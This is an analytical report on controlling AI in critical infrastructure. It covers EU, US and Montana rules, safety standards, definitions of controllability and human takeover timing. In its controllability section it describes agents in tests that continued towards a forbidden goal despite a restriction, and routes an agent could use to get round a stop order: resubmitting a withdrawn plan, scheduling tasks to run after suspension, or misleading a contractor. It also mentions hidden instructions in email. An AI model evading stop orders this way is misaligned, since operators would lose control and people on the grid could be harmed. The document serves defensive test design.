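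The European Union justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. A harmonised standard for Article 14 could specify how to test a stop function and what counts as effective oversight. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, which could partly make up for missing standards.

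Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the start date may keep selling identical units without further certification until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that sells its first voltage controller in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that model for years without meeting Article 14. It is unclear whether the yearly retraining counts as a significant change. The agent would probably lose the exemption sooner, because its developer replaces the underlying model several times a year.

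### Providers assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which is meant to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the procedure. Providers of AI for infrastructure assess their own systems under "internal control", without a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has approved to check products).

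The provider itself verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements and checks its design process, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Smaller companies may supply simplified documentation. The vendor of a small learned controller may well be such a company, so the written evidence could be least detailed for a product that moves equipment directly.

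Missing standards matter more for infrastructure AI than for biometric AI. A provider of biometric AI must go to a notified body if no harmonised standards or substitute specifications exist, but no such rule applies to infrastructure. The vendor of the voltage controller would decide what effective oversight means, choose a test for it and judge whether its own product had passed.

Outside checks are still possible. National authorities supervise infrastructure AI once it is on the market, even when the same company makes the model and the product, a case the EU's AI Office would otherwise supervise. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to infrastructure after considering how well internal control has worked and whether enough qualified bodies exist. If a product falls under certain other EU product laws, the provider must follow the procedure in those laws, which may involve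 an outside body. An AI safety component in a pressure vessel, for example, could get a stricter check than one that protects a city's water supply.

The vendor may also lack the evidence it needs, because it built the agent on another company's model and can't inspect how that company trained it. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs, and adds fines for breaches. A network operator that turned a general office assistant into a safety tool on its own would become the provider. The assistant's maker would then have to disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a prohibition could easily become a standard clause in software licences.

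The AI Act makes control a condition of use and lets companies assess their own compliance. A company that signs a false declaration risks fines and the withdrawal of its product, so the duty still has some force. But nobody independent has to see a system's stop button work before a water company relies on it.

### Montana removed its shutdown duty

Montana came close to a direct requirement. The original title of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) included "requiring shutdown capabilities" for infrastructure under AI control. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, a company using such AI would have had to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed this requirement before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol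 Tracker* still lists it as a law "requiring shutdowns", which may explain why people sometimes describe it that way.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as enacted, requires only a risk management policy, which the company must develop "after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised framework. The Act's examples are NIST's framework, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes as under revision, and an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, apparently a misprint for 42001. The duty is now codified in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). The company does not have to conduct any test or submit the policy to anyone, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough.

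Even this light duty might not apply to the invented operator's products. The Act covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term it does not define. It excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task, and the vendor might argue that the voltage controller does only that. The agent could fall under another exclusion, for software that communicates in natural language to give recommendations or generate content, provided that an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content.

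The rest of the Act makes stricter rules harder to adopt. State and local bodies may restrict the private use of computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Restrictions include any "condition", "test" or "permit", so a controllability requirement would probably count as one. A rule for power stations might still be allowed, because the Act's list of compelling interests is open-ended and already includes risk policies for infrastructure. But a county that required a shutdown drill before AI took over its waterworks would have to be ready to defend the requirement in court.

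New York's reporting order for utilities doesn't require them to show that they can switch off their AI.

### Federal guidance

The most detailed American advice on control is in the voluntary guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025. The agencies say that people remain responsible for functional safety, whichever tools they use, and advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. They urge caution where AI influences control directly, because problems can escalate before staff notice them.

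The agencies recommend mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails. Operators should set safety and performance limits in advance, so that the plant stops using the AI when its output falls below one of them. Their existing safety and incident procedures should also cover the AI's failure states and the ways to bypass or replace it. When buying equipment, operators should negotiate the right to disable AI features themselves, because some devices now come with AI built in.

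Under the guidance, operators should also test the AI first on purpose-built equipment, then on more realistic set-ups that include real hardware, and only then on the live system. They should prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI never needs standing access to that network. The invented operator's agent doesn't meet this recommendation because it has its own account on a server inside the control network. The operator could fix this by having the agent leave its drafts on the business network for a member of staff to transfer.

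The guidance sets no pass marks. The agencies include a worked example, a fictional tool that predicts generator failures, with numerical targets of 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Its safety criterion is that false alarms should be "rare". The agencies give no figure for how fast an operator must be able to disconnect an AI, or how often staff should practise. That is understandable in advice for every sector, but two utilities could both follow the guidance and have very different abilities to take over.

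The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology (OT).

NIST plans to publish a more specific version of its risk framework for critical infrastructure, called a profile, which it announced on 7 April 2026. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists the requirements the profile should address, including deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of failing suddenly). It mentions systems with "verifiable performance guarantees" and monitoring for conditions outside a system's "verified regions of validity". These regions are close to an operating envelope,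 the range of conditions and actions for which a system has been approved.

Their document is a concept note that asks industry what the profile should contain. It also aims to help operators adopt AI with more confidence, so the profile is unlikely to become a list of reasons to refuse AI. The call for deterministic behaviour may be the hardest requirement for agents to meet. A developer can reduce the randomness in a language model until the same text tends to produce the same answer, but a slightly different email from a contractor could still produce a very different switching plan.

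### Safety standards written for conventional equipment

The main international standard for devices that must work in an emergency is IEC 61508. It covers safety functions performed by electrical and electronic equipment, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It assigns each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often the function may fail.

The 2010 edition addresses AI directly in a table of software design techniques, which lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. The entry covers only software that uses AI to correct faults, and a designer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying the choice and agreeing it with the assessor. It is therefore not a ban on AI in safety functions, though people sometimes cite it as one. The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle.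 Engineers are supposed to derive software from written requirements and trace each part of the design back to one of them, but nobody can do this for the individual numbers inside a neural network.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers a way to sort the cases. It begins with the AI's role. At usage level A, the AI is part of the equipment that performs the safety function, and at level B engineers use it only while developing that equipment. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it, perhaps by causing emergencies more often. At level D, separation prevents any effect. The report then divides the technology into three classes:

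- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify other methods that would give the necessary assurance.
- Class III: nobody can yet identify such methods.

The voltage controller is probably at level C, since the protective relays work without it but a bad run of tap changes could make them trip. Its technology is arguably class II. The agent also seems to be at level C, because its plans determine the conditions the relays must handle, but its technology looks like class III. Classifying systems this way is more useful than a ban or a general permission because it identifies the cases in which nobody knows what evidence to ask for.

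A technical report contains no requirements, however, so no company can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor that would contain requirements, the TS 22440 series. A separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers controllability itself.

IEC 61508 has stricter rules than the AI Act on assessor independence. The higher the safety integrity level (SIL), the more independent the assessor must be from the designers, and at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. IEC 61508 isn't itself a law, though regulators and customers often insist on it. An AI safety component under Annex III can go on sale without the outside assessor that a conventional shutdown device needs at SIL 4.

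### Nuclear power: control before a licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces binding control requirements in advance, through reactor licensing. Its general design criteria, which date from 1971, apply to whatever technology a plant uses.

The criteria focus on the protection system, the equipment that shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong. It must act automatically, and it must go to a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or is disconnected. It must also be separate enough from the ordinary control system to keep working if that system fails, and staff must be able to test it while the reactor runs. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that the NRC has written into its rules, also requires that people in the control room be able to start the protective actions by hand.

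These rules do not mention AI, but they restrict it considerably. A learned controller could in principle adjust pumps on the ordinary control side, because the protection system would still shut down the reactor if the controller made a serious mistake. Putting the same controller inside the protection system would be far harder, because the applicant would have to show the NRC that it is reliable enough before operating it. For smaller changes to a licensed plant, the owner screens the change first and needs NRC approval only if it crosses set thresholds, such as more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. Some AI could therefore be installed without prior NRC review. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, so the current wording may change.

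The nuclear approach is difficult to copy elsewhere. A reactor has an agreed safe state, which is shut down and cooled. An electricity network has no equally simple safe state, because cutting off the power is itself the harm. Nuclear plants are also few and expensive enough for a regulator to examine each one closely, whereas a vendor might sell a voltage controller to hundreds of utilities.

| Instrument | Binding? | Control duty | Evidence demanded | Who checks |
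|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure safety components | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | People can oversee, override and stop the system | Technical documentation and a quality management system | The provider; national authorities once the product is on the market |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes, in force | None; a risk policy after deployment | The policy itself | Nobody named |
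| Guidance from CISA and partners | No | Human in the loop for active control; return to non-AI operation | Staged tests, logs and thresholds that the operator chooses | The operator |
| NIST profile for critical infrastructure | No; at concept stage | Fail-safe operation and graceful degradation proposed | Not yet written | Not yet settled |
| IEC 61508 | Where a law, regulator or contract requires it | Safety functions work at the required SIL | Traceable design, tests and failure calculations | An assessor, from a separate organisation at SIL 4 |
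| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | None; sorts AI by role and technology | None | Nobody |
| US nuclear design criteria and IEEE 603 | Yes | Protection fails safely, stays separate from control and can be started by hand | Design analysis before licensing, then periodic tests | The NRC; the plant's owner screens smaller changes |

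## What "controllable" must mean before it can be tested

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop an AI system. American nuclear rules require that a reactor shut down safely even if its ordinary control system has failed. Both rules concern control, but a product could satisfy one and break the other. Control theorists, car engineers, standards committees and AI researchers also use the word "controllable" in different senses. They disagree about which states a system must be able to reach, whether the word describes the AI model or the whole installation, and whether the AI has to cooperate. An engineer has to settle these points before designing a test.

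### Steering a system to any state

The most exact definition comes from control theory. A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behavior. The system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time.

For a system that changes in steps, engineers often write x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). Here x(k) is the state at step k and u(k) is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input pushes it. After two steps the state is:

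x(2) = A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1)

The inputs appear only next to AB and B, so they can push the state only in directions that combine the columns of those two matrices. Reaching every state of n numbers takes n independent directions, and steps after the nth never add a new one. The test is therefore to put B, AB and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, side by side in a matrix and find its rank, the number of independent directions among its columns. According to lecture notes from UTA, inputs can drive the system to any desired state if and only if the rank is n. Strictly, this property is called reachability, but course notes from Purdue University show that it is equivalent to controllability whenever A has an inverse, as it does in the following example.

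Let A = diag(0.9, 1.1) and B = (1, 0). Without any input, the first number in the state shrinks by 10% a step and the second grows by 10%. The input acts only on the first number. AB = (0.9, 0), so the matrix [B, AB] has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0). Its rank is 1, but controllability requires rank 2. Whatever the input, the second number after k steps is 1.1ᵏ times its starting value, so it more than doubles in eight steps.

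Suppose the first number is a voltage error, which a transformer's taps can correct, and the second is a cable's excess temperature, which the taps can't affect. Better control software would not change that. According to UTA's notes, adding inputs can solve the problem. For example, a switch that takes load off the cable would add a second column, (0, 1), to B and raise the rank to 2.

A related property, observability, is whether an engineer can work out the system's state from the available measurements. If the only meter measures voltage, its readings don't depend on the cable's temperature, so the cable can overheat without anyone noticing.

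The rank test doesn't match what safety requires. If the 1.1 in the example were 0.8, the system would still fail the test, but the cable would cool by itself. A system that passes can still be dangerous, because the test allows inputs of any size and any route between states. A real tap changer has a limited number of positions, and a route that passes through overvoltage destroys appliances. For infrastructure, a better requirement is that from every state in the operating envelope, staff or backup equipment can bring the plant to a safe state without causing harm on the way.

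### Measuring how far people can steer a language model

Nobody can write down A and B for a large language model. *When control meets large language models* (2026) reviews attempts to treat these models as dynamical systems anyway, with their internal representations as the state. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) instead treat a conversation as the system, with the user's prompts as the inputs and some measurable feature of the text as the output. They estimate by sampling which outputs a user can reach, without using the model's internals.

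The researchers sort the possible outputs into N groups and ignore any group whose probability is below a chosen cutoff p. The chance that m random prompts all miss a given group at or above the cutoff is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any such group is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With two groups, safe and unsafe, a cutoff of 1% and 95% confidence, this requires 368 samples from one starting conversation. They repeat the process for many starting conversations and keep the outputs they could reach from all of them.

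In one experiment, researchers asked three small models to write text at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model the requested and achieved levels. Without examples to imitate, no model covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target despite the feedback. Larger versions of Qwen did better, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

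These models are much smaller than those behind commercial agents, so the scores may not carry over. The method's limits matter more. Cheng and colleagues warn that a guarantee holds only for the chosen prompts, starting conversations and scoring method. The cutoff can also miss rare but dangerous behavior. An agent that wrote a dangerous plan once in 200 attempts on average would fall below a 1% cutoff and have about a 16% chance of producing none in 368 attempts.

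The invented operator wants its staff to be able to steer its agent to safe outcomes, without anyone being able to steer it to unsafe ones. Making every output reachable is therefore also the wrong goal for a control room. A contractor's email is an input too, and if every plan has some input that makes the agent write it, an attacker may find the input that produces a lethal plan.

### The machine or the whole installation

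In car safety, controllability depends on people as well as the machine. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines it as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside help. These people can include passengers and bystanders, according to FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving. Engineers grade hazards from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. They combine this grade with the severity of the harm and how often the driving situation arises to set the required safety level. For a life-threatening hazard in a common situation, a change from C1 to C3 raises that level from B to D, the strictest.

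The same steering fault in the same car might be C1 in a car park and C3 on a motorway. Similarly, whether control-room staff could prevent damage after the voltage controller fails depends as much on their meters and backup equipment as on the controller.

*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an opinion article written when GPT-4 was new, argues that engineers can't run this analysis on language models. Nobody knows the models' capabilities well enough to estimate severity, and the models aren't divided into parts whose failures engineers could study separately. The article suggests that only controllability can probably be estimated, from how far people are in the loop. This is too pessimistic about an agent with narrow permissions, since the operator can work out the worst result of any plan in the queue. Counting the people in the loop can also overstate control, because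 a person who approves every plan without reading it adds none.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, is closer to what a tester needs. It sets two conditions for controllability:

- The system can show its state to an authorised person or outside system well enough for them to control it.
- The system can accept and carry out their instructions, which then change its state.

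The specification treats a controllable AI product as two joined systems, one that performs the AI task and one that provides the control. It defines control transfer as a change in who or what is in charge. One side takes over a set of control points, such as switches or software functions, and the other releases them. If the voltage controller fails to release the taps when the backup regulator takes over, the two could move the taps back and forth against each other. Designers therefore have to plan for uncertainty on both sides of a transfer. They should also consider the time and energy it takes and its side effects.

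Under the ISO/IEC definition, a safe state must not have *or lead to* unwanted consequences or loss of control, and an uncertain state counts as unsafe. If a voltage controller stops and its frozen taps cause low voltage hours later, it did not stop in a safe state. If staff can't tell whether the agent has stopped, they have to assume that it hasn't. In the worst case, which ISO/IEC calls "out of control", a system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because a communications link has failed.

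A tester must still decide where the system ends. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. Managers can describe it as a machine with an outside inspector or as one system that includes the inspector. The same choice arises with the switching agent. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous mistake in one plan out of 50 and the approving staff catch nine in ten of these mistakes. If the system includes the staff, it fails in one plan out of 500.

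The public is exposed to the second figure, so a controllability requirement should apply to the whole installation, including its staff. The tester then needs evidence of how often staff catch the agent's mistakes, as well as how often the agent makes them. The staff's catch rate may fall as the agent improves, because people may stop looking for mistakes once they become rare.

### Control before the harm, oversight after it

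Laws often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood distinguish them. In their account, control is operational and happens before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and it serves to detect failures, correct them or create incentives to avoid them. Staff who reject a switching plan before SCADA can execute it are exercising control, while a manager who reads last month's plans and finds a bad one is exercising oversight.

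Oversight meant to prevent harm only works if people also have control. An alarm can warn staff of overvoltage, but they need some way to act on the warning. Oversight alone may be enough when people can easily undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, but not when the harm is irreversible, as in an electrocution.

By these definitions, Article 14 mostly requires control, although the Act's term is "human oversight". California's SB 833 would require control where staff can approve actions in advance, but periodic review, which is oversight, would probably suffice for the voltage controller.

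Control also requires a known system and enough feedback, according to early results in control theory that Manheim and Homewood cite. When equipment acts too fast for people to intervene, as a car's fuel injection does, engineers define the limits in advance and build them in. This is possible for the voltage controller because it has a short list of commands. A person's approval may mean little when the effects are hard to understand. Manheim and Homewood make this point about changes that language models make to complex software, whose consequences even the developers often can't foresee. Switching plans are easier to judge because staff can simulate a plan's effects on the network before approving it.

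### Obedience and enforceability

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define an AI system as controllable if authorised people can interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it with explicit signals while it runs, and if it remains useful when no such signal is active. Without the usefulness requirement, an agent that refused every task would count as perfectly controllable. A voltage controller that disconnected itself at every small fluctuation would be easy to stop but not worth buying, so a contract should also limit needless disconnections.

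Li and colleagues divide controllability into five properties:

- Authority: higher-priority signals prevail over the task and the agent's own plans.
- Interruptibility: a stop order halts the activity in time, and the agent can't continue by another route.
- Enforceability: something blocks forbidden actions during use, so that safety doesn't rest on training alone.
- Persistence: the agent can't forget or bypass an order later in a long task.
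- Auditability: the system keeps records that let people inspect what happened.

A system can have either the first or the third property without the other. An obedient agent stops because it has learned to follow stop orders. With an enforceable stop, a separate component blocks the agent's actions whether or not it would have obeyed. Most training methods aim at obedience, but Li and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe behaviour doesn't guarantee that an agent will yield to authority. In their tests, agents often acknowledged a restriction but continued towards the forbidden goal.

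Obedience is still useful, because a cooperative agent can finish a half-written message to a crew or report which plans are incomplete. But testers can only sample obedience, since the agent may behave differently in the next situation. Enforceability is easier to test because the model needn't take part. Engineers can replace the agent with a simple program that attempts every harmful action the agent's accounts allow, then check whether the stop still works. Li and colleagues propose an architecture in which a control layer handles every tool call before it takes effect, but they present it as a design target that nobody has fully built.

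### Six testable claims

An operator can combine these definitions into six claims about the whole installation, each of which a test could prove false. The claims apply within a stated operating envelope. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Claim | Voltage controller | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff can see the relevant state | The screen shows voltages at the ends of lines as well as at the 40 metered points, and whether the controller or its backup is in charge | The screen shows every plan in the queue and every message sent, using the servers' own records |
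| 2. An authorised command reaches the system | Staff can disconnect the controller from the control room or, if the link is down, at the substation | Staff can suspend both of the agent's accounts, even if the company network is down |
| 3. The command takes effect in time | The controller moves no equipment after the next ten-second cycle | Within one minute, the agent can send no messages and none of its waiting plans can go to SCADA |
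| 4. The plant reaches a safe state | Conventional regulators keep the voltage within limits everywhere, including at the next evening peak | Staff can finish or reverse any plan in progress without endangering a crew or cutting off a hospital |
| 5. The AI cannot cancel the command | The controller has no connection to the disconnect switch | The agent cannot restore its access, resubmit a withdrawn plan or have someone else carry it out |
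| 6. Claims 1 to 5 survive updates and attack | They hold after retraining and when an attacker falsifies measurements | They hold after a change of model and when an email contains hidden instructions |

The operator's voltage controller would fail claim 1 today, because staff have no reading from the far ends of the lines. More meters would fix that, as would a calculated estimate that engineers had checked against temporary meters. Staff also need to see what the agent has done and which documents it relied on. The agent's own summary is weak evidence, because a mistake that spoiled the plan could also spoil the summary.

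Claim 2 fails if the stop command relies on the part of the system that has broken. For the voltage controller, engineers can cut the communications link during a test and see whether someone at the substation can still disconnect it. They can also design the controller to hand over automatically when it loses contact with the control room. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window doesn't test this claim, because the agent has to interpret the text and choose how to act on it. Suspending an account takes effect on the server, so it doesn't depend on the agent's response. The system must also check that the command comes from someone with authority, or an attacker could switch off the AI at the worst moment.

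The limit in claim 3 must be based on how fast harm develops and leave staff time to notice the problem. Plans that staff have already approved need separate treatment, because they remain in SCADA after the agent's accounts are suspended.

Claim 4 is about the plant, so a test of it must continue after the AI stops. As in the example of the overheating cable, if the backup regulator can't influence a quantity that is growing, disconnecting the AI won't bring the plant to a safe state, however quickly staff do it. The agent is hardest to stop safely partway through a plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps and staff discover a mistake after the sixth, when a crew has started work and a hospital depends on its last remaining supply line. Freezing everything could leave the hospital exposed for hours, and reversing the steps could energise the line the crew is working on. Staff therefore need a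 safe way to continue from every step. Without a complete specification of a safe plan, engineers can test the claim for particular kinds of plan, but not yet for every plan the agent might write.

Claim 5 is easy to check for the voltage controller if the disconnect switch is a separate device. If the switch is a function on the computer that runs the model, one crash could disable both. The agent has more ways around a stop. It has no permission to change a plan's approval status, but it could submit the same steps under a new title, set up a task to run after its suspension, or email a contractor who believes the request is genuine. So the claim must cover the effects of the agent's actions as well as its accounts. The first two routes depend on software permissions, which engineers can test. The third depends on whether crews accept switching instructions that control-room staff have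 not confirmed.

An update affects some claims more than others. Retraining the voltage controller doesn't alter a separate disconnect switch, so the results for claims 2 and 5 should remain valid. But the new version might run the network closer to its limits, leaving less time to intervene and a harder state for the backup to recover from. A new model behind the agent could use the agent's existing permissions in ways the old one didn't. Changes in the surroundings matter too, even if the software stays the same. Manheim and Homewood describe a driverless car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong, which works only if someone is there to notice. If the car starts making deliveries with nobody inside, this safety measure may fail. The network operator could make a similar mistake by testing with a full night shift and later reducing it.

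One attack can defeat several claims at once. If the voltage controller and the control-room screen use the same sensors, an attacker who falsifies the readings can make the controller push the voltage too high while staff see a normal display. Staff would then have no reason to use the disconnect switch, even though it works. To test claim 6, engineers therefore have to falsify the sensor readings on a test system and check whether staff get a warning from an independent source.

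## Taking control back in time, and running without the AI

Even with an accurate display and a working disconnect switch, staff need enough time to use the switch, and the plant must be able to run without the AI afterwards. An operator can measure whether a plant meets both requirements.

### The time budget

Taking over from an AI system involves four steps. Someone or something has to detect the problem, and a person or device has to decide to act. The control transfer to a person or a backup comes next. Finally, the equipment has to move and affect the plant. People regain control in time only if:

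detection + decision + control transfer + physical effect < time to harm

The clock starts when the AI first does the wrong thing, which may be well before an alarm sounds.

On a power grid the time to harm can be a few seconds. European grids run at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz), and the frequency stays there only while generation matches demand. When a power station drops out, the remaining generators make up the difference from the energy of their own spinning parts, so they slow down. Engineers describe this store of energy by the inertia constant, H, which is the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full rated power from it alone. The energy varies with the square of the speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. That is why a 2 appears in the formula:

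fall in Hz per second = (share of generation lost × 50) / (2 × H)

If a 50 Hz grid loses 5% of its generation and its inertia constant, H, is 5 seconds, the frequency falls at 0.05 × 50 / (2 × 5) = 0.25 Hz a second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49 Hz in four seconds, and continental European grids start cutting off customers automatically. No control-room crew can detect the loss, decide what to do and act in that time. If an AI system were responsible for responding to the loss, its backup would have to be automatic too.

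A town's reservoir gives staff much more time. Suppose it holds 6,000 cubic metres, the town draws 1,000 an hour, and the pressure becomes too low once 2,000 remain. If an AI system wrongly switches off the pumps that fill it, staff have four hours to get them running again. The alarm might take 10 minutes, the decision 20, the transfer of control 5 and the pump restart 15, a total of 50 minutes. Other failures leave less time. If the same system overdoses the water with chlorine, staff have only until the water reaches the nearest tap, and a valve that slams shut can burst a pipe in seconds. An operator therefore needs a separate time budget for each hazard.

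The invented network operator's voltage controller, which can move a transformer's taps one step every ten seconds, lies between these cases. Suppose each step raises the voltage by 1%, the voltage starts 3% below its upper limit and a fault makes the controller keep stepping up. The fourth step, 30 seconds after the first, takes the voltage over the limit. Staff might need 20 seconds to get an alarm, 40 to decide, 10 to transfer control and 30 for the backup regulator to start lowering the voltage. The total is 100 seconds, 70 seconds too long to prevent the breach.

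If the operator limits the controller to one step a minute, the fourth step comes three minutes after the first and staff have 80 seconds to spare. However, the controller then responds more slowly when clouds pass over customers' solar panels. The spare time disappears if the person on duty is on the phone and takes two minutes to decide, so the time budget has to allow for slow staff responses as well as typical ones.

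Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, recommend the same remedy in general terms. They applied safety-engineering methods to a coding agent working inside an AI company. They say that if an AI acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene, the system should slow the AI down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up. They also cite OpenAI's figure that its monitoring of internal coding agents takes 30 minutes to lead to a review, which would be too slow to stop a bad switching plan.

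### How the time ran out in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 provides real timings, although AI did not cause it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European transmission operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected or cut their output quickly.

A runaway rise in voltage caused the blackout. Generators and power lines exchange reactive power, which does no useful work but strongly affects the voltage, and a plant that absorbs it holds the voltage down. As the voltage rose, some plants disconnected to protect their equipment and stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The timings below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, and Power Magazine's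 *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin rising at many points in Spain | 0 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW of generation | 57 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW | 76 |
| 12:33:17–18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW | 77–78 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe | 79 |
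| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 81 |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops and the system has collapsed | 84 |

Staff had shunt reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E, and staff could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch it by hand. They had disconnected some reactors only minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. pv magazine reported that operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

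The first large trip came 27 seconds before the collapse. The voltage had been rising for almost a minute, but it had been fluctuating since the morning, so staff had little reason to treat the rise as an emergency. In Spain, the voltage stayed above 110% of its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to a section of the official report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so an alarm set to the same rule would not have sounded.

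The frequency fell faster than in the worked example. ENTSO-E (2025) said in its preliminary account that the frequency reached 48.0 Hz between 12:33:18 and 12:33:21. If it was still near 50 Hz at the start of those three seconds, it fell by roughly 0.7 Hz a second.

Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid, worked as designed but still failed because it was designed mainly for a shortage of generation, and the problem was excess voltage. In AI testing terms, it passed verification but failed validation. A fallback for the voltage controller could fail in the same way if engineers tested it only against the faults they designed it for.

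The investigators recommend switching shunt reactors automatically because people are too slow to do it. A simple device with a voltage threshold can do this without machine learning.

### What a person in the loop contributes

Even when people have enough time to take back control, they may not use it well. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on flying and driving.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right, while the others monitored them unaided. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that reliable instruments contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases. Psychologists call this automation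 bias.

In the earlier example, staff caught 90% of the switching agent's dangerous mistakes, and one plan in 500 got through with such a mistake. If they caught only 59%, about one plan in 120 would. Trained engineers may do much better than students in a laboratory, but the operator can't assume they catch 90% without measuring it.

Workload also affects how well people catch automation failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people on a flight simulation in which automation monitored the engines while they steered and managed fuel. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation was consistently reliable detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well. Control-room staff who approve switching plans between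 phone calls are closer to the people who had several tasks at once.

People also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, an early form of AI, and then made it fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Those who had still taken part in the decisions lost less awareness than those who had only watched.

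Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control of an automated car when prompted, in situations that were not urgent. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds. These times exclude the time needed to notice a problem, because the car told the drivers when to take over. Even so, the typical attentive driver would have missed the four-second deadline in the grid example.

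The evidence that manual skill fades is mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even among pilots who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that the network operator's staff might remember how to move a tap but struggle to work out which tap to move.

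None of these experiments took place in a power control room, so their numbers are only a guide. But their results point in the same direction as the National Academies study that HFES cites. The operator therefore has to measure how often the person in the loop fails, as with any other component.

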